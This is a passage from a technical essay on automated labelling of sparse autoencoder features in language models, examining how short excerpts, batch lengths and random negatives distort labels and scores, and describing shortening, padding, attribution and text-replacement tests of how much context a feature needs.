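Some features disappear from the sample altogether. Paulo and colleagues counted them over 10 million tokens of RedPajama v2, a collection of web text, then varied the length and the corpus. The second corpus was a version of the Pile without copyrighted material, which they consider closer to the SAE's training data. The figures are averages per layer.

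| Corpus | Batch length | Features that never fired | Features that fired fewer than about 200 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| RedPajama v2 | 256 | 15% | 30% |
| RedPajama v2 | 1,024 | 5% | Not reported |
| The Pile | 256 | 1% | 15% |

On the Pile, 99% of features fired at least once with batches of 256 tokens (third row), so most of those that didn't fire on RedPajama needed a different kind of text. The difference between the first two rows therefore doesn't show that a tenth of the features need more than 255 tokens of preceding text. Longer batches may also change the kind of text, for instance by including reference lists and page footers, which seldom come near the start of a document. Corpus and length are therefore confounded, and there is no figure for the Pile at 1,024 tokens that would help to separate them.

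The Pile result suggests a rough upper limit: at most about 1% of the features, or 1,300 per layer, need more than 255 tokens of context to fire, and some of those may just be rare. This limit covers only features that always need distant text. The Okafor feature would count as firing because of the stories in which the surname comes back quickly, even though the pipeline had missed every long-distance case.

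A pipeline can also miss features because they rarely fire. Only about 10% of the 16,000 features in a smaller SAE for the same model fired fewer than 200 times on the RedPajama sample, compared with 30% in the larger SAE. Paulo and colleagues think the larger SAE learned more features specific to its training data. So as SAEs grow, a fixed sample of text will miss more of their features for reasons unrelated to context length.

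### Cutting excerpts for the explainer

The explainer receives 40 excerpts of 32 tokens, each an eighth as long as the text the model had read by the end of a batch. The active token can be anywhere in the excerpt, so if its position is evenly spread, the explainer sees about 16 tokens before it on average, and sometimes none. If a story introduces Dr Okafor 100 tokens before repeating her surname, collection would keep both mentions, but the excerpt showing the repeated surname would omit the introduction.

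Paulo and colleagues accepted this limit because longer excerpts would mean either showing fewer examples or paying for a much more powerful explainer. They also argued that scoring is now cheap enough to filter out bad explanations. But filtering by score can miss a wrong label for a long-range feature, because the label can still score well when the scorer's excerpts omit the same evidence as the explainer's.

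They did test other excerpt lengths. The table gives median scores, where guessing would score about 0.5.

| Excerpt length | Fuzzing | Detection |
|---|---|---|
| 16 tokens | 0.75 | 0.74 |
| 32 tokens | 0.76 | 0.74 |
| 64 tokens | 0.74 | 0.70 |

This supports 32 tokens as a default for ordinary features but provides little evidence about long-range ones. A median can stay the same while a minority of features gain a lot, and 64 tokens would still be too few for many of the features that Paulo and colleagues set aside. The small drop in detection at 64 tokens may mean that the extra text distracted the explainer or scorer, both versions of Llama 3.1 70B compressed to 4 bits per weight.

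### Cutting excerpts for the scorer

The token counts Paulo and colleagues report imply that the scorer's excerpts are also short, though they don't give the length directly. Detection takes 17,000 input tokens to score one feature on 100 excerpts. About 11,900 of these are repeated text that the provider can cache, presumably the instructions and worked examples. That leaves 51 tokens per excerpt, including the description and the numbering. Another score, which compares numerical representations of the description and the excerpts, uses 4,000 tokens for 100 excerpts, or 40 each. Both figures fit excerpts of about 32 tokens and rule out anything close to 256.

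Both the explainer and the scorer need enough context. Suppose the explainer is given whole articles and produces the correct description, "surnames of people the text has already introduced". The scorer is then given "Okafor declined to comment" with a few words on either side, and has to predict whether the feature fires. That excerpt doesn't show whether the article introduced Okafor earlier. The correct description might score no better than "surnames in news reports", and a pipeline that kept the higher-scoring label could easily discard it.

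Paulo and colleagues also tried judging a description by the feature's effect on what the model writes. The scorer reads a continuation that the model produced while they artificially strengthened the feature, so it doesn't need to see the text that originally activated the feature. However, a feature's effect doesn't reveal what it responds to. The prompts were also at most 64 tokens long and ended at the first token on which the feature fired.

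### Lengths in use

| Work | What the length applies to | Tokens |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL neuron explanations (2023) | Texts that the model and explainer read | 64 |
| Gao and colleagues | SAE training | 64 |
| Bloom's GPT-2 Small SAEs | SAE training | 128 |
| Luo and colleagues | SAE training, main experiments | 256 |
| He and colleagues | SAE training | 1,024 |
| Gemma 2 9B SAE | SAE training | 1,024 |
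| Paulo and colleagues | Activation collection | 256 |
| Paulo and colleagues | Explainer excerpts | 32 |
| Paulo and colleagues | Scorer excerpts | About 32 (inferred) |
| Delisle and Tan | Evaluation of other groups' SAEs | 128 |

The original neuron pipeline used short texts and showed the explainer everything that the model had read, though the explainer could still misread it. Compared with that pipeline, Paulo and colleagues' pipeline lets the model read four times as much text but shows the explainer half as much. A feature can therefore fire because of text that the explainer can't see.

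Some projects have increased their training lengths without increasing the other lengths to match. Delisle and Tan, for example, used 128-token sequences to test SAEs trained on 1,024-token sequences. This was adequate for their purpose, but it doesn't show how well those SAEs work beyond the first 128 tokens. Anyone publishing labels should state all four lengths, because "this feature fires on surnames" means something different if nobody looked more than 16 words back.

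### What longer excerpts would cost

Forty excerpts of 32 tokens total 1,280 tokens per feature, while forty of 1,024 tokens total 40,960, or 32 times as many. Paulo and colleagues put the cost of explaining a million features at $200, so using the longer excerpts would cost about $6,400 if cost scales in proportion to tokens.

The cost should rise by less than 32 times, because the instructions and the written description don't get longer. But the $200 looks too low. Paulo and colleagues' scoring costs imply a price of about $0.34 per million tokens for Llama 70B, and at that price the short excerpts alone would cost $436 for a million features. EleutherAI also estimated that explaining 1.5 million GPT-2 features with Llama 3.1 would cost $1,300, or about $870 per million features. The estimates below therefore range from the figure based on $200 to the one based on $0.34 per million tokens.

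| Excerpts shown to the explainer | Excerpt tokens per feature | Estimated cost per million features |
|---|---|---|
| 40 of 32 tokens | 1,280 | $200 to $440 |
| 10 of 128 tokens | 1,280 | $200 to $440 |
| 10 of 1,024 tokens | 10,240 | $1,600 to $3,500 |
| 40 of 1,024 tokens | 40,960 | $6,400 to $14,000 |

Even the highest figure is only slightly more than the cost of scoring with short excerpts, which is about $12,600 to run both detection and fuzzing on a million features. Longer excerpts would also be most expensive in scoring. On the same assumptions, using 100 excerpts of 1,024 tokens would cost about $40,000 per million features for each method, or $80,000 for both.

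Most projects don't need a million labels. For 10,000 features, the long version would cost up to $140 to explain and about $800 to score. Many research groups could afford that, and for 100 features the cost would be negligible.

These are prices from 2024 and 2025. At current prices, the cost of reading 40 long excerpts for each of a million features is 41,000 times the model's price in dollars per million input tokens. That is about $4,100 for a model at $0.10 and about $123,000 for one at $3. So price still justifies short excerpts for labelling an entire large SAE with an expensive model, but not for labelling a few thousand features with a cheap one. The explainer's context limit doesn't justify them either, since Llama 3.1 could already read about 128,000 tokens at once in 2024, and each feature needs only 41,000.

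The better argument for short excerpts is that a model may fail to find the one relevant sentence in 40 pages of text. Newer models are stronger than Llama 3.1 70B, but a lower price is not evidence that they can find that sentence.

The pipeline could also lengthen the excerpts without using more tokens by showing fewer of them. When Paulo and colleagues reduced the number of excerpts from 40 to 10, the median fuzzing score fell only from 0.76 to 0.73, and detection from 0.74 to 0.71. Ten excerpts of 128 tokens would use the same number of tokens as the current 40 excerpts. If the pipeline put the active token near the end, these longer excerpts would often include an introduction 100 tokens back, but they wouldn't reach one 500 tokens back.

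Excerpts can't usefully be longer than the batches they come from, so the batches must be lengthened first. Using 1,024-token excerpts would require collecting the activations again in batches of at least 1,024 tokens. This is safe for the Gemma SAE, which was trained on sequences of that length. For an SAE trained on sequences of 64 or 128 tokens, the money would be better spent training a new one on longer sequences.

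## How a short window distorts labels and scores

When the text that caused an activation lies outside the excerpt, the explainer still has to write a description. Paulo and colleagues instruct it to give one short description of what the excerpts have in common and not to list possible interpretations. Their prompt doesn't include the option of answering that the cause may lie further back. So the explainer describes whatever the excerpts share, which may be a single token, an accident of the sample, or almost nothing.

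### Labels that name only the token

EleutherAI gives the example of a feature that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". The label "the word 'stop'" fits every excerpt in which the feature is active, but it also covers bus stops and full stops. The context this label omits is one word back, so any excerpt would include it. With the Okafor feature, the excerpts given to the explainer don't include the missing context at all.

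In *From Input to Output*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested a feature in Gemma 2 2B on each of the 255,994 ordinary tokens in the model's vocabulary, one at a time, and it never fired. When they put "Despite" in front, 39 tokens activated it, including "soundness" and "flawless". An explainer given only those 39 tokens might well label the feature "words of praise" and miss that "Despite" has to come first.

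A label of this kind is easy to test, if the tester thinks of it, by finding the same token in other contexts and checking whether the feature fires. Comparing the token's frequency with the feature's takes less work and can show that the label is too broad. Suppose surnames make up 1% of the tokens in a corpus and the feature fires on one token in 10,000. Then at most one surname in 100 activates it, so "surnames" can't be an adequate description, however well it fits the excerpts.

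### Labels too vague to exclude anything

If the active tokens differ between excerpts, the explainer can't describe the feature by naming a token. EleutherAI encountered this with a Pythia feature that was active in a task about people's biographies. Llama 3 70B described the active tokens as mostly function words and punctuation, and the tokens before them as having nothing in common. The model produced a better explanation only when it was also given a list of words that the feature promotes, such as "her", "she" and "herself". EleutherAI concluded that the feature is better described by its effect than by its input. The feature may also depend on an earlier mention of a woman, but EleutherAI didn't test that.

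Paulo and colleagues report a vague label for a feature that responds to food, often leftovers. Given excerpts from the whole range of activation strengths, the explainer produced a label about tokens near prepositions, articles and words for possession or quantity, a description that fits most English text. This label scored 0.54 on detection and 0.57 on fuzzing, compared with a median of 0.51 for labels assigned at random. Given only the strongest excerpts, the explainer produced a label that identified the food and scored 0.89 on both. Weak excerpts, rather than a short window, hid the pattern in this case, but a window that cuts off the cause of the activation would have the same effect.

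### Labels for a coincidence

The excerpts can also share a property unrelated to the feature. Paulo and colleagues' prompt has an optional part that makes the explainer reason in steps. Its worked example uses three excerpts containing idioms such as "over the moon". In the sample answer, the explainer identifies the idioms, checks for anything it missed, and adds "positive sentiment" to the label because all three excerpts are cheerful. If half of all excerpts with idioms were cheerful, three chosen at random would all be cheerful one time in eight. An explainer can think of dozens of such properties, so the excerpts will usually share some of them by chance.

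Showing more excerpts quickly reduces the risk that they all share a property the feature doesn't respond to. If such a property holds for 80% of a feature's excerpts, it has an 11% chance of appearing in all of ten excerpts and about a 1 in 7,500 chance of appearing in all of 40. Showing fewer excerpts to make room for longer ones therefore increases the risk. This matters less if the longer excerpts contain the real cause, because the explainer then has a better pattern to find.

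Coincidental similarities among excerpts can lead an explainer to write a very confident label. Given one feature's strongest excerpts, Paulo and colleagues' explainer described the feature as the concept of a buffer that separates or protects one thing from another, with examples from chemistry and computing. The feature also fires on "buff", "buffs" and the television character Buffy. The buffer label scored 0.80 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection, while a less tidy label that covered all these uses scored 0.95 and 0.93.

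Giving the explainer a fresh sample of excerpts tends to reveal such an error, because the label changes. The error is harder to detect when the label names a property that really does accompany the feature. News stories often introduce people and return to them later, so the explainer would probably give the label "surnames in news reports" again for a new sample.

### The best score a short window allows

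A short window limits a scorer's accuracy, whatever description the scorer is given. Suppose half of the test excerpts come from places where the feature is active, and half from places where it isn't (the negatives). Let $W$ be the text in the scorer's window, $P$ the distribution of $W$ when the feature is active, and $Q$ its distribution among the negatives.

1. Whatever description it has, the scorer ends up calling some windows active and the rest inactive. Let $A$ be the set it calls active.
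2. It is right about an active excerpt with probability $P(A)$, and about a negative with probability $1 - Q(A)$.
3. Each kind makes up half of the test, so its accuracy is

$$\tfrac12 P(A) + \tfrac12\big(1 - Q(A)\big) = \tfrac12 + \tfrac12\big(P(A) - Q(A)\big).$$

4. The largest value that $P(A) - Q(A)$ can take, over every possible set $A$, is by definition the total variation distance between $P$ and $Q$. A scorer reaches it by calling a window active whenever that window is more probable under $P$ than under $Q$.

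The best possible accuracy is therefore

$$\tfrac12 + \tfrac12\,\mathrm{TV}(P, Q).$$

The distance is 0 if active and inactive windows look the same, and 1 if no window could be both. Guessing on some windows doesn't help, because it only averages over several choices of $A$.

A better description can lead the scorer to a better set $A$, but it can't change $P$ or $Q$. A longer window can change them, and it never lowers the limit, because an ideal scorer could ignore the extra text, though a real one may get distracted by it. The choice of negatives also affects the limit, because it determines $Q$. The limit applies to accuracy in the long run, so a scorer can exceed it by luck on a small test. With 200 excerpts, a scorer that is guessing will usually get between 43% and 57% right.

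### An invented example

In this example, which uses made-up figures, a feature fires on a name if the text introduced that name more than 200 tokens earlier. The explainer, working from 32-token excerpts, labels the feature "names". We assume that the scorer applies every label perfectly and that the words around a name give no clue to when the text introduced it.

If the negatives are random excerpts, perhaps 5% of them contain a name. The label "names" is right about every active excerpt and about 95% of the negatives, which gives

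$$\tfrac12(1.00) + \tfrac12(0.95) = 97.5\%.$$

If every negative instead contains a new name, the label is still right about every active excerpt but wrong about every negative, so it scores 50%.

With random negatives, the total variation distance is 0.95, so no label can score above 97.5% with 32 tokens. With new names, the distance is zero, so every label scores 50%, including the correct one.

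| Label | Window | Random negatives | Negatives with new names |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Names" | 32 tokens | 97.5% | 50% |
| Correct label | 32 tokens | 50% to 97.5% | 50% |
| "Names" | Whole document | 97.5% | 50% |
| Correct label | Whole document | 100% | 100% |

The correct label has a range in the second row because the scorer's window doesn't show whether the text introduced the name earlier. If the scorer treats every name as already introduced, the label scores 97.5%. If it requires the introduction to be in the window, it marks nothing as active and the label scores 50%. The correct label therefore ties with the wrong one at best and can score up to 47.5 points lower.

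A pipeline has to both lengthen the scorer's window and change the negatives. If the scorer sees the whole document but the negatives remain random, the correct label scores only 2.5 points higher than "names". Changing the negatives without lengthening the window reveals that "names" is a poor label, but doesn't give the correct label a high score.

Real text would give some clues, because writers tend to use a full name at first and a bare surname later. If 70% of the active excerpts had a bare surname and only 20% of the new-name negatives did, the label "surnames without a first name" would score 75% with 32 tokens, well above chance, even though it would be wrong about what activates the feature.

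### Random and matched negatives

The original pipelines mostly used random negatives. Paulo and colleagues acknowledge in an appendix that this is a problem, because most features are active on less than 0.1% of the text and a random excerpt will seldom contain the token in question. Random negatives therefore can't show whether a feature fires on a token in general or only in a particular context. EleutherAI's early version of detection used 20 random negatives per feature. If 5% of random excerpts contain a name, a set of 20 will include one such excerpt on average, but 36% of the time it will include none, and the test then can't show that the label "names" is too broad.

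Simulation has a similar weakness because researchers usually run it only on excerpts where the feature is active. A scorer with the label "the word 'stop'" could mark every "stop" and still get a high correlation.

EleutherAI also tried harder negatives. For each feature, they found the ten others with the most similar directions in the autoencoder and used those features' strongest excerpts as negatives. Detection accuracy fell from over 80% to about chance, and recovered as they moved to less similar features. The fall overstates how bad the labels were. Similar features often fire on the same text, and EleutherAI hadn't removed excerpts on which the feature being tested was also active, so some answers scored as wrong were right. The excerpts were also short, so some may not have included the text needed to tell the two features apart. Checking the feature's own activation on each candidate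 would remove the mislabelled negatives, but the excerpts would still be short.

Later work supports the general finding. In *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) choose negative sentences similar to those that activate the feature. They report that existing explanations tend to be too broad and that close negatives are better at proving them wrong.

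Liu and colleagues had a language model write test sentences, some that should activate the feature if its description is right and some near misses that shouldn't. They then ran the model being studied on both kinds, testing 50 features in each of five layers of Gemma 2 2B. The initial descriptions passed 94% of the near-miss tests in the first layer but only 74% in layer 24. The share of intended examples that activated the feature fell less, from 92% to 86%, so the descriptions of features in later layers erred mainly by being too broad.

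After an agent revised the descriptions in light of the failures, those for layer 24 passed 94% of the near-miss tests as well. Sentence-length tests were enough to find better boundaries for most of these features. This suggests that most of the over-breadth had a local cause, even though later layers have had more chances to collect distant context.

Near misses written from a label also don't test for conditions that the label omits. A model asked for near misses to "surnames in news reports" might offer surnames in recipes or first names in news reports, but it would have no reason to offer a surname that the story hasn't introduced yet. The sentences meant to activate the feature would test this label better, because most of them would use a surname without introducing it first, and the feature would not activate.

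Counterexamples can also expose the opposite mistake, a label that implies a feature needs more context than it does. In *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) examined features that seem to represent reasoning because they are more active on worked solutions than on other text. Inserting a few associated tokens into text that involved no reasoning made between 45% and 90% of these features fire, depending on the setting. A search for long-range features will probably also find many that fire in long, thoughtful passages because of a word like "therefore".

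### When detection and fuzzing disagree

Detection tests a label on whole excerpts, while fuzzing tests it on marked tokens, so a large gap between the two scores is a useful warning that the label may be missing a condition. Paulo and colleagues describe a feature labelled as verbs that link a subject to additional information, often in a formal tone. It scored 0.90 on fuzzing and 0.43 on detection. The scorer could tell that a marked "is" was a linking verb, but without marks it had to decide which excerpts contained the right sort of linking verb, and the label gave it almost no help. It rejected real examples and accepted unrelated sentences containing "is" or "calls". The gap doesn't show whether the missing condition is distant or is nearby and was overlooked.

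Fuzzing scores can also be misleadingly high because the marks give the scorer too much information. A feature labelled as web addresses with query parameters scored 0.97 on fuzzing but only 0.19 on simulation. The scorer mostly had to tell marked addresses from other marked text in fuzzing, whereas in simulation it had to work out which part of the address activates the feature, which the label didn't specify.

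Agreement between the two scores is less informative than disagreement. The label "names" in the invented example would do well on both. Random negatives seldom contain a name, and fuzzing picks its wrongly marked tokens at random from the same excerpts, so they would usually be words like "declined" or "to". Fuzzing would catch the mistake only if an excerpt contained a second, newly introduced name and the marks fell on it. EleutherAI suggests making fuzzing stricter by replacing the active token with a synonym that doesn't activate the feature, or by rewriting the context around it. Rewriting would help when the relevant context is nearby, but the pipeline can't rewrite an introduction it has already cut off.

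### High scores that fail on new text

Another way to test a label is to write new text from it and check whether the text activates the feature. EleutherAI generated ten new examples from each of 300 descriptions of GPT-2 features. For a significant fraction of the descriptions, none of the examples activated the feature. EleutherAI suspected that either the model writing the examples did it poorly or the descriptions left out critical context.

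*SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) gives more recent figures for labels from Neuronpedia, a public website that hosts SAE features and their descriptions. The figures cover two layers in each of three open models. Text written from the default labels, which GPT-4o mini produced, activated the feature between 16% and 38% of the time. The range was 19% to 56% for labels by Claude Sonnet 4.5 and 19% to 54% for labels by GPT-5. Labels from stronger models usually did much better, but in one of the six layers GPT-5's labels did slightly worse than the defaults.

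One example is a feature for the programming language Dart, whose default label mentions coding syntax and web development. A sentence about HTML buttons fits that label but gave an activation of zero, while a sentence about Dart's own libraries activated the feature strongly. The label is too broad, but a 32-token excerpt could easily contain the missing detail. The low success rates therefore reflect every kind of labeling failure, and the share due to distant context is unknown.

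Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested features without using labels. They gave GPT-4.1 mini 15 excerpts that activate a feature and asked for ten new texts like them. Among 1,347 features with automated interpretability scores of at least 0.9, 82 activated on at most half of their new texts, including 23 that activated on at most a fifth. With only ten texts per feature, chance may account for some of the 82, but it is a poor explanation for the 23. The new texts were not obviously at fault either, because human judges who didn't know where each text came from called 79% of the texts that failed to activate the feature indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% of those that did activate it.

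These figures are weak evidence about long-range features, because Tian and colleagues had removed most of those features in advance. Their excerpts had ten tokens on either side of the active one, and they kept a feature only if it still activated on at least 90% of its excerpts when they ran the model on each excerpt alone. They report that many features failed this check, which together with a minimum frequency requirement excluded 79% of the features in their largest autoencoder. The 82 failures therefore occurred among features that mostly don't need distant text, so the failure rate is probably higher among features that do.

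In early trials, Tian and colleagues also added automated descriptions to the request for new texts, and the resulting texts activated the features less often. The researchers attribute this to descriptions that were sometimes too general, so a label can be worse than no label for someone who already has the excerpts.

### Filtering labels by score

Paulo and colleagues propose filtering out bad labels by score, which works for labels vague enough to score near chance. Any sensible threshold would remove the label about prepositions and articles.

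Filtering by score works less well for coincidences. The "buffer" label scored 0.80 on fuzzing and 0.74 on detection, while the pipeline's medians were 0.76 and 0.74. A filter set at the median would keep this label, even though a much better one existed.

Filtering labels by score can keep a wrong label that names only the token and discard the correct one. In the invented example, "names" scores 97.5% with random negatives and passes almost any threshold, while the correct label may score as low as 50% and be discarded. Raising the threshold makes this worse. The filter is reliable only to the extent that the scorer's window contains the evidence and the negatives include cases that the wrong label would misclassify.

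A high score also doesn't establish that there was anything worth labelling. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) compares trained SAEs with versions in which some parts stay fixed at random values. On automated interpretability, the partly random versions scored 0.87 and the trained ones 0.90. An earlier test by Bricken and colleagues, on a model with shuffled weights, suggested the same.

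A low score is just as ambiguous. Paulo and colleagues scored features from an untrained SAE with random weights, which should have no particular meaning, and got medians of 0.55 on fuzzing and 0.54 on detection. A real long-range feature with a useless label would score about the same. So would a feature that has a clear effect on the model's output but no simple pattern in its input. Paulo and colleagues found one that makes the model produce words about reputation, and its detection score was only 0.6. In their sample, features with low fuzzing scores were on average slightly easier to explain by their effects on the output than features with high scores.

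A project that drops every feature scoring below 0.7 will therefore lose long-range features along with the noise, and its published labels will make the model seem to rely on nearby text more than it does. It would be better to mark the low-scoring features "unexplained at 32 tokens" and retest a sample of them with more of the preceding text.

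## Testing how much context a feature needs

Finding out how much context a feature needs requires the model, the SAE and some text on which the feature fires, but not an explainer or a scorer. The easiest test is to shorten the text and see whether the feature still fires. If it doesn't, attribution can suggest which earlier words it depended on, and replacing those words can confirm this. Another test is to put a suspected cue word into unrelated text and see whether the feature fires without its original context.

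### Shortening the text

Take a token on which the feature fires, and rerun the model on that token and only the $k$ tokens before it, for $k$ = 8, 32, 128 and 512. If $a(k)$ is the feature's activation in the shortened run and $a$ its activation with the full text, the ratio

$$r(k) = \frac{a(k)}{a}$$

gives the share of the activation that survives. The context requirement is the smallest $k$ at which this share reaches 90% and stays there for longer windows.

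In the Okafor story, the introduction begins at token 120 and the surname comes back at token 620. The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Tokens before the surname | Activation | Share of full activation |
|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0 | 0% |
| 32 | 0 | 0% |
| 128 | 0.4 | 5% |
| 512 | 7.6 | 95% |
| All | 8.0 | 100% |

The feature therefore needs between 129 and 512 tokens of context. A binary search would find the exact number in at most nine more runs. It should be close to 500, where the window first includes "Dr Amina Okafor".

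A sudden jump in the curve, like this one, suggests that the feature depends on a single piece of evidence. A feature for formal writing might instead recover 20%, 45%, 75% and 92% of its activation at the four lengths, because the evidence accumulates across the text. In that case, there is no single sentence to show the explainer. A feature for organic chemistry might already recover 95% at 32 tokens.

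One example per feature isn't enough, because the same feature can need different amounts of context in different texts. The Okafor feature might need only 15 tokens in a story that repeats the surname in the next sentence. If 28 of 40 examples need fewer than 32 tokens and 12 need hundreds, the median will be under 32 and won't reflect the 12, so it is better to report the whole distribution. The examples also have to come from long documents, because collecting them from short passages misses the long-distance cases.

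Shortening the text can also switch a feature on. A feature for names that the text hasn't mentioned before would be inactive at token 620 of the full story, but would fire there if the introduction were cut. Tests that cover only the tokens where a feature fires will miss this dependence. Adding some similar tokens where the feature is inactive, such as other surnames, addresses this.

The test takes little compute because a single shortened run gives the activation of every feature in the SAE. In the million-feature SAE that Tian and colleagues studied most closely, about 107 features are active on an average token. Testing 10,000 random tokens at the four lengths would cover about a million activations and require the model to process 6.8 million tokens, fewer than Paulo and colleagues' pipeline processes just to collect its examples. The sample would mostly contain features that fire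 often, so rare features would still need their own examples.

### How many features fail on short snippets

Tian and colleagues come closest to a census of this kind, as a by-product of the filter mentioned earlier. The filter kept a feature only if it still fired on at least 90% of its snippets with ten tokens of context on either side. Each feature had 15 snippets, ten from its strongest activations and five sampled by strength, so it could fail on only one. All the snippets came from 128-token sequences that the researchers had run through Gemma 2 2B.

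The table gives results for SAEs of five sizes from Gemma Scope, Google's public collection. All were trained on the same layer, and each count is an average over five or six SAEs of that size.

| Features in the SAE | Features tested | Features that passed | Excluded |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65,000 | 2,336 | 1,144 | 51% |
| 131,000 | 2,438 | 990 | 59% |
| 262,000 | 2,381 | 798 | 67% |
| 524,000 | 2,339 | 629 | 73% |
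| 1 million | 2,278 | 485 | 79% |

Across 112 smaller SAEs, with between 4,000 and 65,000 features, the same filter excluded 35% on average.

Tian and colleagues also dropped features with fewer than 15 examples in two million tokens, but rarity explains little of the loss. The percentages above, which come from an appendix, reflect the 90% rule alone. The researchers started with 2,500 features per SAE, and the ones they didn't test were presumably too rare. For the largest SAEs, that is about 220 features, compared with about 1,790 that failed on short snippets.

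This result doesn't show that 79% of features are long-range, because ten tokens is a very short window. Many of the excluded features may need only 15 or 20 tokens, which could fit in a 32-token excerpt. The pass mark is also strict. If each snippet had a 5% chance of failing for some trivial reason, the filter would exclude 17% of features, and with a 10% chance it would exclude 45%.

The share of features excluded also varies with the SAE's training method, ranging from 25% to 50% among SAEs with 65,000 features for the same Gemma model. The amount of context that features appear to need therefore depends partly on how the SAE divides up the activations.

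Other aspects of the filter make the figures too low. A snippet passed if the feature fired at all, even at a tenth of its original strength, whereas the context requirement uses a threshold of 90% of that strength. The model also never read more than 128 tokens, so features that need more context could not fire and were not counted.

The safest interpretation is that a 21-token snippet fails to reproduce the behaviour of most features in a large SAE. Even that is a concern for anyone who labels features from excerpts only slightly longer. A pipeline can run the same check on its own 32-token excerpts with very little compute, and it should mark any feature that fails, because the explainer would be describing excerpts that don't activate the feature.

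### What else changes in a shorter text

A feature can fail to fire on a shortened text for reasons other than the missing evidence. For example, shortening the text also moves the token, in this case from position 620 to position 32. This matters most in models like GPT-2, especially when the SAE is run on texts longer than those it was trained on. A feature that fires at position 620 only because the SAE has stopped working properly there will not fire at position 32, so it will appear to need long context.

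For many models, every text should also start with a special marker, and some features activate strongly on it. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt, 2026) examined public SAEs for Llama 3.1 8B and found that a feature labelled as monetary values and financial information had an activation of 156 on the marker. It also found that activations on the marker can be orders of magnitude higher than on ordinary words. If a test recorded the highest activation anywhere in the excerpt, that value would come from the marker at every length, and the feature would seem to need no context. The test should therefore record the activation on the original token only. Both the full and shortened runs should include the marker, because without it an ordinary word takes the first position and the model may process that word unusually.

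If shortening the text gives the tested token one of the enormous activations that Delisle and Tan describe, or removes one, the token's features will also change for reasons unrelated to meaning. On tokens with these activations, about 63 of the 64 active features in Delisle and Tan's SAEs for Qwen 2.5 7B and two other models were at least slightly aligned with the dominant direction, which leaves almost no room for anything else. In Llama 3.1 8B, the enormous activations occur mainly at the first position, and leaving that position out reduces the dominant direction's share of the variance from 97% to 3%. In Qwen the share stays at 99.7%, so skipping the first token isn't enough.

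Recording the length of the activation vector in both runs reveals such cases. The exact cutoff seems to matter little. For a public set of SAEs for Qwen models, Delisle and Tan tried cutoffs of 5, 10 and 20 times the median length, and each excluded about 0.8% of activations in the early and middle layers they tested.

Shortened texts also tend to begin in the middle of a sentence, which is unusual in training data. Tian and colleagues provide some indirect evidence that abrupt openings matter. In about 30% of the new texts that GPT-4.1 mini wrote for them, the token meant to activate the feature had five or fewer tokens before it. Most of these texts still activated the feature, but they failed more often than texts with longer openings. Eight features with high interpretability scores never activated on their new texts, and Tian and colleagues suspect that for three of them the texts started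 too abruptly.

Padding controls for most of these problems. It replaces the earlier text with unrelated text of the same length that begins normally and ends at a sentence boundary, so the token keeps its position. If the Okafor feature is inactive after both deletion and padding, it probably depends on the missing text. If it stays at 7.8 after padding but is inactive after deletion, shortening the text caused the drop. Trying several unrelated passages helps, because one of them might happen to introduce somebody called Okafor.

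A second control is to shorten texts for features that fire on a particular word wherever it appears. If 6% of those activations disappear when the texts are cut to 32 tokens, a 6% loss for another feature is not evidence that that feature depends on context.

### Attribution by position

Once shortening has shown that a feature needs distant text, attribution can suggest which part. The simplest version is the direct feature attribution that Kissane and colleagues used for SAEs trained on the outputs of attention layers. For each head $h$, the SAE's input includes the weighted sum $z_h = \sum_j A^h_{tj} v^h_j$, where $t$ is the token being tested and $j$ runs over the tokens up to and including it. Let $w_h$ be the part of the feature's encoder weights that reads head $h$. Before the ReLU, and leaving out constant offsets, the feature's activation is

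$$\sum_h w_h \cdot z_h = \sum_j c_j, \qquad c_j = \sum_h A^h_{tj}\,\big(w_h \cdot v^h_j\big).$$

The contribution of token $j$, written $c_j$, is large if some head attends strongly to that token and the information the head retrieves from it matches what the feature responds to. One run of the model gives $c_j$ for every earlier token.

For the Okafor feature, the introduction might contribute 5.2 from the surname, 1.1 from "Dr" and 0.7 from "Amina". The last 32 tokens might contribute 0.6 and everything else 0.4. The total is 8.0, and the introduction accounts for 88% of it. Real contributions can be negative, and some percentages can then exceed 100.

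The formula treats the attention weights $A$ as fixed, so it credits a token only for the information a head takes from it. But tokens can also affect where a head attends. In the line-width example, certain heads use the model's count of the characters so far to help find the last line break. Attribution would credit the line break and could give the counted words almost no credit, even though adding ten more words would change the result.

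Attribution can also make the evidence look closer than it is. If a summary of a long sentence is stored at a full stop 20 tokens back, attribution will credit the full stop, and a reader may conclude that 20 tokens are enough. Shortening the text to those 20 tokens would expose the mistake, because it removes the sentence being summarised. When the two tests disagree about distance, the shortening test is more reliable.

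The formula is exact only for SAEs on attention outputs. Most public SAEs work on the residual stream, where a feature can also depend on earlier layers and on MLPs. Kissane and colleagues have a recursive version that traces contributions back through earlier attention layers, holding the attention weights and the model's normalisation fixed, but it can't trace them through MLPs, which aren't linear. For a residual-stream SAE, attribution can therefore help choose which words to test next, but its percentages are unreliable.

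### Replacing the distant text

The most direct way to test a suspected cause is to change only that part of the text. In the Okafor story, this means replacing "Dr Amina Okafor" with another title and name of the same token length, so that later tokens keep their positions, and leaving the surname at token 620 unchanged. If the activation falls from 8.0 to 0.5, the feature depends on the introduction.

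The test needs a control, because any change to the text might alter the activation slightly. Changing a different person's name at a similar distance should leave the activation near 8.0. The replacement should also make sense in context. Random tokens would remove the evidence too, but they might affect the rest of the story in ways an ordinary name would not.

Repeated evidence can make a real dependence hard to detect. Suppose the story also uses the full name at token 400. Changing only the first introduction might leave the activation at 7.4, and changing only the second might leave it at 7.5, which makes both look unimportant. Changing both might reduce it to 0.3. So if attribution finds several likely causes, the experimenter needs to replace them together as well as one at a time. Kissane and colleagues' pets feature would suit this test, since a passage about pets usually contains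 many relevant words at different distances.

Replacing the name changes a fact, while a paraphrase such as "the clinic's director, a doctor called Amina Okafor" changes only the wording. If the new name stops the feature from activating and the paraphrase doesn't, the label can refer to the introduction of a person. If both stop it, the feature may depend on something narrower, such as "Dr" followed by a full name. Kissane and colleagues found this kind of narrow dependence when they changed a single "and" between two names.

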